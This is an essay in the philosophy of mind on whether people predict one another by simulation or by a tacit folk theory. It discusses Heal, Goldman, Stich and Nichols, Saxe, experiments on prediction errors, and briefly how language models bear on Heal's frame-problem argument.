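Simulation theorists could reject the definition of tacit knowledge instead. Robins quotes Goldman as saying that there is a "tolerably clear contrast" between simulation and theory, so any account of tacit knowledge that erases it is implausible. Currie and Ravenscroft responded to Heal in much the same way. Robins objects that disliking what a definition implies is not a good enough reason to give it up, particularly when nobody has offered a replacement and psychologists find the idea behind it useful. She also thinks simulation theorists have the burden of proof, because they presented their view as an alternative to an existing theory.

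A possible replacement would add that something counts as a theory only if it could be wrong about the thing that contains it. That would rule out the spare heart. It also fits Stich and Nichols's view that a theory of mind can consist of misinformation. But it might also rule out grammar, the standard example of a tacit theory, because the grammar in a speaker's head can hardly be false of the way she herself speaks. Perhaps eliminativists should never have been comfortable with that example. Everyday physics suits them much better, because people's tacit beliefs about how objects move can be quite wrong.

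Stich and Nichols themselves held that theory-theory wins only if the theory people use to predict others lies outside the system they use to make their own decisions. Jerry Fodor had pointed out to them that people might make their own decisions by consulting a theory of decision stored in the head. If so, a person who predicts others by running her decision-making system off-line would be simulating and using a theory at once. Stich and Nichols agreed that the simulation theorists would win in that case.

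Davies calls this a heroic step for theory-theorists, since it may leave them defending the claim that people have two copies of the same theory, one for deciding and one for predicting. That claim is very hard to believe in some cases. The psychologist Paul Harris asked his readers to imagine guessing which sentences other English speakers had judged ungrammatical. You would do well, surely because you asked yourself how each sentence sounded. You are unlikely to have a second grammar just for other people. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols agree, but they point out that the method tells you what other speakers believe about the sentences, not what they will do.

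Heal thinks that nothing very important about the mind could depend on location. Stich and Nichols have to say that you simulate Ruth if you predict her by running your own mind offline, but that you use a theory if you carry a spare mind and experiment on that instead. Yet you seem to be doing much the same thing in both cases.

Her example is a fair criticism, but where the theory is stored does affect whether it could be false. Damage to the spare mind would spoil your predictions without affecting your own decisions, whereas damage to your only mind would affect both. A separate store might also contain no mind at all, just a collection of beliefs about people that were wrong from the start. So an eliminativist has more reason to hope that the theory is stored separately than that it is part of the predictor's own decision-making.

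Another option is to require a theory to consist of something like sentences, or to contain causal laws, as Goldman suggested in 1992. Heal prefers a requirement about sentences to one about location, but doubts that the brain will fit neatly into either category. She asks what we should say if it turns out to be "a great connectionist tangle". Davies, like Stich and Nichols, points out that refuting a narrow version of theory-theory would do little to support simulation, because people might predict each other with stored information that contained no sentences or laws.

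In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), Stich and Nichols write that it is pointless to ask whether simulation or theory wins, because there is no well-motivated place to draw the boundary between them. They would rather distinguish the processes that people have proposed and find out which ones the mind uses. That is good advice for psychologists, but eliminativists also need to know whether a given process could contain a mistake about the mind, and only some of the proposed processes could.

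Wringe (2009), in *Simulation, theory and collapse*, holds that the argument does not refute simulation theory even if the theory is left unchanged. As Robins reports his reasoning, if simulation theory is true, then so is theory-theory in the broad sense, but theory-theory could be true without simulation theory, and this makes simulation the deeper explanation. He compares two explanations for a colleague being out of her office, that her car is not in its usual place and that it is a national holiday. The holiday explains the missing car, but not the reverse. Robins answers that any detailed version of theory-theory would be deeper than the broad version in the same way, and that we can't compare true explanations until we know which ones are true. Her answer is fair, but Wringe seems right that a simulation theorist can accept Heal's argument and still have something informative to say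 about how people predict each other.

### One ability as an extension of another

Heal's own response is to stop treating the dispute as one about mechanisms. She claims that the ability to think about thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about their subject matter, whereas theory-theorists suppose that the two abilities are separate. The argument about the heart accepted the simulation theorist's account and showed that it made theory-theory true. Heal says that the same strategy can't work against her claim, because if one ability is an extension of another, it can't follow that the two are separate, however one defines tacit knowledge.

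This is correct, but it changes what theory-theorists have to believe. Many of them would say that people have a tacit theory if the right structure is there, whether or not the ability is separate. In her argument about hearts, Heal assumed that there is a theory for the structure to match. Her second answer to theory-theorists questions that assumption. She suspects that no theory of thinking, or at least none that humans could know, predicts what a person with particular beliefs and desires will conclude. If she is right, a simulator can't tacitly know such a theory.

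The restriction to theories that humans could know is puzzling. People can know a theory tacitly without understanding it, so a theory of thinking too complicated for anyone to learn might still match what goes on in a simulator's head. Heal could reply that no theory would match it, because what a thought leads to depends on what it is about and not only on how the brain works. She is sympathetic to something like this view but does not argue for it. Even if it is right, parts of the brain work in regular ways, so there should be some true theory of those parts for the simulator to embody, though it might not be a theory of thoughts.

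### Imagining the world instead of the belief

Davies raised the danger of collapse in the lecture Heal was commenting on, and thought simulation theorists could avoid it by being careful about what a simulator imagines. She might imagine "I believe that *p*" and "I desire that *q*" and go on to "I intend to do *A*". These thoughts are all about mental states, so whatever takes her from one to the next might embody a theory of mental states. But she might instead imagine that *p*. Then she is thinking about rain, for example, and the mechanisms that guide her thinking do not embody a theory of mind.

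Davies and Stone later developed the idea with an example that Robins describes. Vincent knows that Yvonne believes that *A* or *B* is true and that *B* is not. Let *A* be that her keys are in the drawer and *B* that they are in her coat. To find out whether she believes that they are in the drawer, Vincent goes through four steps:

1. He notes what Yvonne believes: the keys are in the drawer or the coat, and they are not in the coat.
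2. He supposes that the keys are in the drawer or the coat, and that they are not in the coat.
3. He concludes that they are in the drawer.
4. He judges that Yvonne believes that they are in the drawer.

Davies and Stone accept that Vincent needs something like the Me-You Principle to get from step 1 to step 2 and from step 3 to step 4. But the simulation itself is the move from step 2 to step 3, and there he uses a rule of logic:

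> *A* or *B*; not *B*; therefore *A*.

Vincent may know this rule tacitly. But knowing the rule is different from knowing that people usually follow it, and only the second kind of knowledge would be psychology.

Heal had already objected to this kind of answer. Unless Vincent confuses himself with Yvonne, he has to start with a thought about what she believes and finish with another. His supposition about the keys is only part of a longer process. The whole process, from step 1 to step 4, matches the psychological principle that anyone who believes that *A* or *B*, and believes that *B* is false, will believe that *A*. If Vincent could no longer make the logical step, he would lose every prediction that depends on this principle.

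Both descriptions seem to be right. Vincent embodies a rule of logic if we look at the middle of the process, and a psychological principle if we look at all of it. The definition of tacit knowledge allows either choice. But the psychological principle could be false only if Yvonne does not reason as Vincent does. To refute it, an eliminativist would have to show that people draw different conclusions from the same information, which is not what eliminativists believe.

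Robins thinks that Davies and Stone are wrong even about the middle of the process. In her example, Yvonne wants to go to the zoo and will go if it is sunny. Vincent should predict that she will go if she *believes* that it is sunny, but not if she only *wants* it to be. So he has to keep track of which of his inputs are beliefs and which are desires, rather than just think about the weather and the zoo. Robins concludes that he uses information about mental states throughout. She points out that Goldman's own diagrams of simulation use different shapes for beliefs and desires.

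Vincent has to treat beliefs and desires differently, but he may not have to think about the difference while the simulation is running. When you plan your own trip to the zoo, your belief that it is sunny and your wish that it were sunny affect you differently, and you don't have to label them first. Davies's view allows for this, because the simulator has pretend beliefs and pretend desires, but what she believes or desires in pretence is simply that *p* or that *q*. Vincent does need to understand the difference between believing and wanting when he decides how to set up the simulation. He uses mental concepts there, but this is part of the move from step 1 to step 2, where Davies and Stone already admit that he needs some psychology.

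### Decisions and desires

Robins's example suggests that predicting decisions may be harder to defend than predicting conclusions. Ravenscroft (2003) argues that it is in *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*. He finds little risk that someone who simulates theoretical reasoning (reasoning about what is true) thereby uses tacit generalisations from folk psychology. He thinks the risk is very great for practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do) if practical reasoning is Humean, meaning that beliefs never lead anyone to act without a desire. He also thinks there are compelling reasons to accept the Humean view.

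It is easy to see why desire might make a difference. When Vincent predicts what Yvonne will conclude about her keys, he can rely on a rule of logic that mentions only keys, drawers and coats. Now suppose he predicts that Steve, who wants a banana, will go to the store. If we write down only what Steve wants, believes and decides, we get this:

> I have a banana.
> If I go to the store, I will have a banana.
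> Therefore, I go to the store.

Steve's reasoning is logically invalid, like arguing that it must have rained because the street is wet and rain makes the street wet. It makes sense only because the first line is something Steve wants and the last is something he decides to do. Any rule that covers the step therefore has to mention wanting and deciding. The obvious candidate is the law of the practical syllogism, the theory-theorist's favourite example of a folk law.

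A simulation theorist has at least two replies. One is Gordon's, which describes practical reasoning as deciding on the basis of facts and values. On this view, Steve might reason that a banana would be good to have and that the store is the place to get one, and Vincent could follow that reasoning by thinking about bananas and stores. Anyone who accepts Ravenscroft's reasons for the Humean view will reject this, and Gordon would also have to explain how people can want things they think are bad.

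The other reply is that the rule Vincent uses could be an instruction: if you want something and can get it by doing *A*, then, other things being equal, do *A*. People follow this instruction when they make their own decisions, and Vincent follows it when he pretends to make Steve's. It mentions wanting, but it isn't a claim about what people do, so it can't be false, though it might be bad advice. Even if Fodor is right that people decide by consulting a theory of decision, that theory might be about what to do rather than what people do.

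Neither reply would persuade someone who accepts the definition of tacit knowledge and applies it to the whole process. She will say that Vincent tacitly knows the law of the practical syllogism because his predictions about Steve match it. But they match it only if Vincent's own decision-making produces decisions from what he wants and what he believes about how to get it. If it does, the law is true of Vincent, and also of Steve if Steve makes decisions the same way.

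## What errors in predicting other people show

Eliminativists would have a stronger case if people predicted one another from a separate store of beliefs about the mind. Critics of simulation theory have tried to show that people do this by looking for mistakes that a simulator would not make.

### How a mistake could reveal a theory

Stich and Nichols proposed the test in 1992. If a new plane shakes at a certain speed for a reason nobody has thought of, a good model of it will also shake in the wind tunnel. An engineer who instead calculates from a textbook that leaves out the cause will predict a smooth flight. Similarly, if human decision-making has a quirk that most people have never heard of, someone who predicts by simulation has the quirk too, and her pretend decisions should show it. Someone who predicts from a theory will miss the quirk unless the theory covers it.

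Stich and Nichols call a prediction *cognitively penetrable* if it depends on what the predictor knows or wrongly assumes about how minds work. They argue that predictions from a theory are penetrable, whereas ignorance of psychology can't make a simulator's predictions less accurate. So if people regularly fail to foresee human quirks, they are probably using a theory, and the theory is incomplete or false.

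Nichols, Stich and colleagues, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, add that a simulation can go wrong only if one of Goldman's two conditions fails, meaning that the predictor starts with the wrong inputs or makes decisions differently from the other person. An experiment counts against simulation only if it finds a mistake that most people make and rules out both explanations. Correct predictions are harder to use as evidence, since people might reach them with a theory that happens to be right. In *Predicting Others Through Simulation or by Theory?* Perner, Gschaider and colleagues (1999) proposed a method for distinguishing simulation from the use of a theory even when predictions are correct, but most of the debate has been about mistakes.

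### Garments, lottery tickets and suicide notes

Most people think that if someone in a shopping mall asked them to rate the quality of a row of identical garments and let them keep one, they would say they saw no difference and choose at random. When the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tried this in the 1970s, shoppers strongly preferred the garments on the right. With four pairs of pantyhose, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of shoppers chose each pair, from left to right (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*). When the experimenters asked whether position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it, usually with some annoyance.

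Stich and Nichols took a second example from Ellen Langer, who sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office in the 1970s. She let some buyers choose a ticket and handed one to the others. The day before the game, she offered to buy the tickets back. People who had been handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, and people who had chosen one asked for $8.67. Stich described the experiment to several large classes of undergraduates and asked what they would do in each position. Almost none predicted a difference like this.

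In the third example, Lee Ross and his colleagues gave people false evidence that they were very good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters then explained that the evidence was bogus, but the subjects still believed they had the talent. Observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, also continued to believe that the subjects had it. Most people expect someone to drop a belief after learning that the only evidence for it was false. A generation of social psychologists had expected this too, and had relied on it when they deceived their subjects and told them the truth afterwards.

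The third example is especially awkward for simulation theorists. The observers held on to a discredited belief just as the subjects did, which suggests that the quirk is common, yet people who hear about the experiment do not predict it. Theory-theorists can explain all three errors by saying that the folk theory contains nothing about discredited evidence, choosing tickets or the right-hand end of a row.

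### Did the predictors have the right inputs?

Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris replied that the students had probably started with the wrong pretend beliefs and desires. Langer's subjects each experienced one condition and had days to get used to owning a ticket, whereas the students heard about both conditions within a minute or two. Harris similarly argued that people who read about the suicide-note experiment learn almost at once that the evidence was bogus, so they never get the chance to believe it.

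Stich and Nichols accepted that this objection was reasonable and tried Harris's suggestion on a handful of students, leaving a gap between the evidence and the debriefing. Most still made the wrong prediction. They also cited a 1973 study by Günter Bierbrauer, based on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many people obeyed orders to give what they thought were painful electric shocks. Bierbrauer's observers watched a re-enactment in which one subject went up to the maximum shock, and then greatly underestimated how far others would go, even when they had played the subject's part themselves. This is some evidence against the objection, though a person who knows she is acting may not feel the pressure that made Milgram's subjects obey.

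Nichols and colleagues designed a lottery experiment to deal with the objection properly. Thirty subjects judged whether fifteen sentences were grammatical, and each received a ticket for a $30 lottery as a reward. Half chose their ticket from three, and the experimenter handed the others theirs. About five minutes later, he asked each subject how much they would sell the ticket back for. Other people watched a videotape of someone going through the same procedure and predicted his price. Each saw only one version, in which he either chose his ticket or was handed one.

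| Average price | Ticket handed out | Ticket chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the ticket-holders | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Predicted by the observers | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| Predicted, leaving out guesses above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

The difference between the ticket-holders was statistically significant, but neither difference between the observers was. The observers and ticket-holders came from the same population, so their decision-making was presumably similar. The observers had seen everything that happened, and those interviewed afterwards correctly remembered whether the man on the tape had chosen his ticket. Nichols and colleagues concluded that neither explanation open to a simulation theorist was plausible.

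The result is less decisive than they suggest. Once the absurdly high guesses are left out, the observers' predictions differ in the right direction, by $1.15 instead of $4.69. With fewer than forty observers in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance, but the experiment can't show that the observers foresaw nothing.

A study of coffee mugs avoids some of these problems. People tend to ask more for an object they own than they would give up to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, describe an experiment in which George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed students a mug with their school's logo and asked some of them to imagine owning it. These students predicted that they would exchange it for an average of $3.73. When they received a real mug a little later, they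 asked for an average of $5.40. Students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46, perhaps because the others' low predictions had held their prices down.

The predictors in this study were predicting themselves, so they can't have had different minds from the people they were predicting. It also seems easy to imagine owning a mug you have just examined. A simulation theorist could say that imagining this does not make you attached to the mug as owning it does. That may well be true, but then the simulation lacks some effects of the real situation even when the predictor has all the facts.

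Stich and Nichols worried that simulation theorists could explain away any mistake this way. Pretend inputs always differ somehow from real ones, so unless simulation theorists say in advance which differences matter, no experiment can count against their theory. And if small differences spoil simulations, simulation theorists must explain why people usually predict each other correctly.

It is fair to demand that simulation theorists say in advance when people will predict wrongly. The puzzle of why people predict well in some cases and badly in others seems less serious, because many everyday predictions don't depend on small differences. You can predict that Steve will go to the store for a banana even if you imagine his wish for one only feebly. But the price someone asks for a lottery ticket may depend on exactly how attached to it they feel. Nichols and colleagues reply that people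 also predict well from subtle cues, for example when they judge whether a driver will let them into a line of traffic. But drivers get a lot of practice at this, while hardly anyone has practised predicting the resale price of a lottery ticket.

### Whether the effects are real

*Choice or No Choice* (1995), by Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and two colleagues, reports four attempts to reproduce the lottery effect. People who chose their tickets did not reliably ask for more than people who had no choice. The researchers suggested that the effect might depend on how people deal with the seller, what they do while they wait, or what number they have in mind when they set a price. If the cause of the effect is unknown, we can't be sure that the observers had the information they needed.

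Nichols and colleagues answered that their own ticket-holders did show the effect, and that observers who watched the same procedure on tape should have reproduced it, whatever its cause. They added that the new subjects were presumably Austrian, whereas Langer's and their own were American. But they admitted that the argument would fail if there were no effect, since observers who predicted no difference would then have been right. Their own replication had only fifteen people in each group, and four attempts elsewhere failed to find the effect, so the lottery is weak evidence for either side.

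Research on the garment choices has had a similar history. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found that people preferred the right-most object in only one spatial arrangement, and that others could predict this preference if they had enough information to imagine the situation adequately. Harris and Goldman would have expected this, and Kuehberger and colleagues conclude that it strengthens the case for simulation. By itself, it shows only that poor inputs may have caused the earlier failures, since people with good information might also have worked out the answer from a theory.

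Other researchers have disagreed about which position people prefer. Nicholas Christenfeld found in 1995 that when a Californian supermarket stocked identical products in three rows, 52% of the items shoppers took came from the middle row. Nakajima and colleagues found a small preference for the right in Japanese supermarkets, where shoppers choosing from three rows took 422 items from the left, 476 from the middle and 501 from the right. The preference was stronger in a university cafeteria, where diners took roughly twice as many pairs of chopsticks from the right-hand bin as from the left.

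Nakajima and colleagues think the explanation may be that most people are right-handed. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima used a pretext to put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each person's arms, so that they would take items from a shelf with the other hand. People using the right hand took 62% of their items from the far right, and people using the left hand took 63% from the far left.

If the shoppers' choice of garment also depended on which arm was free to reach, the garment study was never a good test of simulation. A simulator runs her decision-making off-line, and there is no reason why this should reproduce such an effect. But the free arm is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the shoppers in the original study also judged the garments' quality. The mugs remain a better example for the critics, since the endowment effect is robust and appears quickly, according to Nichols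 and colleagues.

### Heal's restriction and an amendment

In her 1996 reply to Stich and Nichols, Heal first questioned the test itself. She did not rely on wrong inputs or failed replications. A simulator's ignorance of psychology may be harmless, but a false belief can still spoil her prediction. For example, someone might correctly simulate a woman turning down a job but predict that she will take it because the woman's friend said she would. Someone who is furious may also simulate a calm person badly. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols accepted this and withdrew their claim that simulation is never penetrable. Neither they nor Heal thought that such interference explained the mistakes about tickets, mugs and suicide notes, since nobody had suggested what the interfering beliefs might be.

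Heal explained these errors by arguing that simulation covers only rational or intelligible transitions between thoughts. Owning a mug doesn't make it better, so a simulator shouldn't expect to foresee an owner's sudden reluctance to part with it. The same goes for a belief that persists after the evidence for it is gone.

Stich and Nichols object that people also predict many transitions that are not strictly rational. In an example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Kahneman and Tversky found that 96% of people expected Mr Tees to be more upset, even though he had lost no more than Mr Crane and neither could have done anything about it. If his reaction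 counts as intelligible, a special fondness for a lottery ticket you chose yourself seems intelligible too.

Stich and Nichols give another example from Kahneman and Tversky, about a woman called Linda who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In informal tests, Stich and Nichols found that people predict this mistake quite well. They suspect that Heal calls a transition rational when people can predict it and irrational when they can't, in which case her restriction explains nothing.

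Heal could answer part of this by measuring intelligibility separately from prediction. One group could say whether various reactions make sense to them, and another group could predict the reactions without knowing those answers. If the second group best predicted the reactions that made sense to the first, the restriction would have some content. Mr Tees's reaction would probably count as intelligible, since anyone can see why he keeps thinking about the five minutes. But a critic might still suspect that a reaction makes sense to people exactly when they would have expected it.

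Stich and Nichols themselves suggest a better version of Heal's idea, one that does not rely on rationality. Real beliefs and desires set off many mental processes, and pretend ones may set off only some of them. Experiments would be needed to find out which. If the process that makes owners value their mugs more does not respond to pretend ownership, people will fail to predict the endowment effect even though they simulate and have all the relevant information.

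This version can explain any failure to foresee a quirk, but only after the failure is discovered. Stich and Nichols admit that theory-theory has the same weakness, because a theory-theorist can always say that the folk theory left something out. They suggest looking instead for people with damaged decision-making who still predict others' decisions normally, which would be hard to explain if both abilities depended on the same system. They also suggest using brain imaging to test whether the same areas are active when people decide and when they predict.

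### Saxe's argument from error

We may learn more about how people predict each other from their false expectations than from the quirks they miss. *Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) begins with an example from physics. Many people think an inner tube that flies off the end of a spiral waterslide will keep curving through the air as it falls, as though the slide had given it a curving force. Almost nobody thinks it will curve the other way. If these people were only ignorant, or had used a model slide carelessly, their answers would be scattered around the right one. Because the answers lean in one direction, Saxe concludes that people have a theory of motion and that the theory is wrong.

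Saxe finds similar mistakes in how children think about minds. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sat in front of a dish of red and green beads. The experimenter moved a bead into a bag, and only the child knew that it was green. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, most children said red. The correct answer was that the adult didn't know, or thought it was red or green. Children who failed to set aside their own knowledge would have said green. She thinks that four-year-olds follow a false rule that someone who doesn't know a fact will get it wrong.

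Younger children seem to have a different false rule. In another study Saxe describes, three-year-olds had to say whether a puppet could find out that some water was warm by looking at it or by feeling it. They answered at chance, as if any contact with an object revealed everything about it, although they had looked at and felt the cups themselves. In 1992, Stich and Nichols used a similar experiment, in which four-year-olds inferred what was in a bag but denied that another child could do the same. Stich and Nichols later put less weight on it after critics found problems with the results. Perner's *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* also reports evidence that children do not simulate in the usual tests of whether they understand other minds.

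Adults generally overestimate how well other people reason, which is partly why Milgram's results are so shocking. But they can also be too cynical. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but expected their spouses to take more credit and less blame. Students who did not know the couples expected even more self-serving answers.

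Saxe argues that wrong inputs can't explain these results unless simulation theorists also explain why the inputs are wrong in this particular way. A husband who simulated his wife by answering as he would himself should have expected her to be even-handed. If he made a cynical prediction because he fed in a strong desire to look good, he presumably chose that input because he believes people are self-serving. Saxe accepts that a simulation guided by such beliefs could produce all the errors, but it would then depend on a theory.

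*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* responds to this challenge. According to its abstract, simulation theory can account for the systematic pattern of adults' over-generous and over-cynical predictions, and for children's mistakes about false beliefs. A simulationist could also explain the beads. The child knows that the adult did not see the green bead, so she may try to set aside her own knowledge by ruling out green. That leaves red, which she gives as the adult's belief. On this explanation, she has no general rule about ignorance and errs only because she removes her knowledge from the simulation clumsily.

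The explanation is plausible, so we can't settle the matter from the beads alone. The married couples' mistake is harder to explain this way because it follows a common opinion about human nature so closely. People probably do consult such opinions, at least when asked to estimate how often their spouse will take the credit.

Nichols and Stich drew a more moderate conclusion in a 2003 book that Saxe discusses. They noticed that people are good at predicting what others will infer and bad at predicting biased decisions. They proposed a presumption that accurate kinds of mindreading depend on simulation and inaccurate kinds do not. Saxe disagrees, because a useful theory also usually gives the right answer. She is right that accuracy doesn't prove simulation. But predicting what someone will conclude about any subject would take a very good theory, and her examples of error don't show that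 people have such a theory.

### Egocentric errors

Other mistakes seem to support simulation. People who know something tend to overestimate how much others know about it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. You would make this mistake in the chess game if you expected Ruth to notice your bishop. Saxe grants that simulation theory can easily explain such errors by saying that the predictor did not adjust the inputs enough.

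Goldman uses the term "failure of quarantine" for cases where your own knowledge affects your simulation of someone else. This produces an *egocentric error*, in which you attribute to the other person a state that you would be in yourself. Goldman takes these errors as evidence for simulation because a simulator uses the same system to make her own decisions and to predict other people's, so we should expect her own states to interfere with her predictions. An engineer who uses a theory to calculate how a plane will fly has no similar reason to confuse the plane's weight with her own.

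Theory-theorists can also explain egocentric errors. Anyone who uses a theory to predict Ruth's move still has to decide what Ruth believes, and she can't list all of Ruth's beliefs. The only serious proposal Stich and Nichols know of is that people assume others share their beliefs unless they have a reason to think otherwise. A predictor who does this will make these errors whenever she overlooks such a reason. Stich and Nichols are willing to call the assumption a kind of simulation, but it doesn't require anyone to run her decision-making off-line.

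Saxe also points out that children stop making egocentric errors about desires at least a year before they stop making them about beliefs. Two-year-olds understand that someone else may want something they don't. Since children have had both desires and beliefs all along, she infers that they learn the concept of desire before the concept of belief. Gordon could explain the delay differently, since facts may be harder than tastes to set aside when working out another person's plans. A child who knows where the chocolate is would use that knowledge in any plan to get it, whereas she can easily set aside her own liking for it.

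Frédérique de Vignemont and Hugo Mercier have questioned whether simulation theory can accommodate *altercentric bias*, in which another person's point of view affects your own judgement. For instance, you might be slower to count the dots on a wall if somebody near you can see only some of them. Goldman attributes egocentric errors to leaks from your own mind into the simulation, but in altercentric bias the influence runs the other way. He could say that quarantine sometimes fails in both directions, which is reasonable if real and pretend beliefs pass through the same system. But without an account of when each kind of leak occurs, quarantine would fit almost any mixture of errors, and egocentric errors would be weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

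The following table compares the errors we should expect on each view. The first row is the version of simulation that Stich and Nichols originally attacked, and the second is Heal's version as they amended it.

| How people predict | With the right inputs | With the wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|
| By simulation, using every process behind a decision | They foresee quirks they have never heard of | They make mistakes, often attributing their own knowledge or desires |
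| By simulation, using only some of those processes | They miss quirks that come from the remaining processes | They make the same egocentric mistakes |
| By a stored theory | They miss quirks that the theory omits and repeat its errors | They make mistakes that depend on how they assign beliefs, and these may also be egocentric |

Errors from wrong inputs therefore give little reason to prefer one view over another. If people miss a quirk even when their inputs are right, as they seem to with the mugs, that counts against the view in the first row but not the other two. The best evidence for a stored theory would be a false expectation that matches people's beliefs about minds and that they hold even with the right inputs, and the married couples' expectations come closest to this.

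### Whether the folk theory is false enough

If Saxe is right that people use a theory, simulation theorists could no longer tell eliminativists that everyday predictions rest on no theory that could be false. Parts of that theory would already have proved false, including the cynical view of spouses and the four-year-old's rule about ignorance.

These errors are small compared with the one that eliminativists have in mind. We correct them by describing people's beliefs and desires more accurately, as we would correct a mistake about why Susan left the building. Even the study of suicide notes seems to show that beliefs can survive the loss of their evidence. An eliminativist could describe the result without mentioning beliefs, by saying that people go on giving high estimates of their own ability, but the experiment gives her no reason to prefer that description.

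Omissions are even weaker evidence against folk psychology. A theory that leaves out the endowment effect is incomplete, but everything it does say might still be true. And if people fail to predict the effect because imagining ownership doesn't trigger the right process, they may have no theory about ownership at all.

In Saxe's comparison with physics, people who expect the inner tube to keep curving are wrong about how it moves. The curving force they imagine does not exist, but the tube and its motion do. An eliminativist has to show that beliefs are like the imagined force. Mistakes about how beliefs change are not evidence of this, just as mistakes about the tube's path are not evidence that it never moves.

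The shoppers' denials are more useful to Saxe because they concern self-knowledge. The shoppers were confident that position had not affected them, but they were apparently wrong. She mentions that in the 1960s Daryl Bem found that people explaining their own actions often made the same errors as observers who had only read about them. He concluded that people explain themselves with the same causal theory they apply to others. If he is right, people's reports about themselves are weak evidence against the claim that the theory is false.

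This is a limited difficulty for Goldman, who needs people to classify their own states without a theory. The shoppers were wrong only about why they preferred a garment, and someone can recognise her own preference by introspection and still have to guess at its cause. To cast doubt on the existence of preferences, an eliminativist would need evidence that people are wrong even when they report having one.

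## The frame problem and mindreading learned by language models

People often predict correctly what someone else will conclude, even about complicated subjects. Heal thinks no theory of mind could explain this success. Her argument has become easier to test since language models began to make similar predictions. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to continue text, and usually train further to act as an assistant. Nobody gave these models a theory of mind, and they have no human mind to use as a model of other people's.

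### Why relevance is hard to put into a theory

*What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (Chow, 2013) explains that the frame problem began in artificial intelligence. Researchers who wanted a robot to reason in logic found that they had to state both what each action changes and everything it leaves unchanged. For a robot moving a cup, they had to state that the walls keep their colour, the door stays shut, and so on. Philosophers later reinterpreted this as the problem of explaining how people pick out the few facts that bear on a question without checking everything they know.

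Heal complains that the debate about simulation had largely ignored the problem, because theory-theorists used such simple examples. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. What a person concludes depends on which of her countless beliefs she finds relevant.
2. Nobody can state a theory of which beliefs people will find relevant.
3. People often predict one another's conclusions correctly anyway.
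4. The best explanation is that they think about the subject matter themselves and rely on their own sense of what is relevant.

In *Simulation, Theory and Content*, Heal (2003) gives the deliberately odd example of a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has measles. The standard test comes back negative, so you predict she will conclude that he does not have it. It seems irrelevant that Henry VIII was Welsh. But suppose the doctor knows that the test is unreliable for people with a rare genetic constitution, that this constitution is common among the Welsh, and that her patient claims to be descended from Henry VIII. Now you would expect her to order more tests before deciding.

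A theory-theorist might propose a law that someone who believes a reliable test for a disease was negative will conclude that the patient does not have the disease, unless she believes that the test fails for people like him. But she might think that he is lying about his ancestors, or that a king who died in 1547 is too distant a relative to matter. Each possibility requires another exception, and the exceptions have exceptions. The phrase "other things being equal" covers them all without specifying which things matter. Yet once you know what the doctor knows, you can easily predict her conclusion by thinking about the test and heredity yourself, and seeing that the negative result no longer settles the question.

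If people made such predictions from a theory, they would have acquired a tacit solution to the frame problem as small children. Heal finds this hard to believe. In *How to Think about Thinking* (1995), she added that a theory that predicted conclusions without any thought about their subject matter would be a shortcut. The doctor could apply it to herself and reach a diagnosis without thinking about measles.

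The second premise can mean either that nobody has stated such a theory or that no human being could ever know one. The first claim is clearly true. Heal suspects that the second is also true, but says she has not shown it.

### Replies to the argument

Theory-theorists can answer that a theory may be tacit even if no one has managed to state it, as they do when critics ask for the laws of folk psychology. But the comparison with grammar is weaker here, because a grammar covers one limited subject, whereas almost anything the doctor knows might affect her diagnosis. A separate theory of mind would need its own copy of what the predictor knows about measles, heredity and Welsh kings, and would have to grow whenever the predictor learned about something new.

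Denying that the theory has to work alone is more promising. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols imagine Nichols having to predict who Stich would think became president if Bill Clinton, then in office, died. Nichols might use a tacit theory of how people revise their beliefs, but he can't apply it without knowing what else Stich believes, and they have never discussed the matter. So he assumes that Stich shares his own beliefs that the vice president takes over and that Al Gore is vice president. He also has to assume that Stich has no beliefs about conspiracies or impending coups that would stop him from concluding that Gore became president.

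This account makes a tacit theory much smaller, because the theory doesn't have to include the predictor's knowledge of politics. But something still has to select the beliefs about succession and coups from everything Nichols knows. If he selects them as he would when wondering about the succession himself, he is relying on his own sense of relevance, as Heal says.

Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, accept that people routinely use co-cognition to predict others, and say this is so obvious that nobody has ever denied it. In their view, Heal is attacking an imaginary opponent who thinks that knowing about a subject does not help in predicting people's thoughts about it. They may be right that she has few real opponents, but their concession is useful against eliminativists. If people predict a doctor's diagnosis partly from what they know about measles, that part of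 the prediction does not rest on a theory of mind that could be false.

Nichols and Stich deny that co-cognition is necessary. In their example, Pam belongs to an exotic New Age religion, and Jack is an atheist who knows nothing about it. Jack hears that Pam believes Sam's "karma has been prigilated to his nsisim" and that a "hostile bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear". He can't tell whether Pam believes Sam will lose his Clear. He then hears four more of her beliefs, including that hostile bekongs succeed unless a person has a certain kind of protection, and that people whose karma has been prigilated cannot get that protection. Now he can work out that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear, although he still doesn't know what a bekong is.

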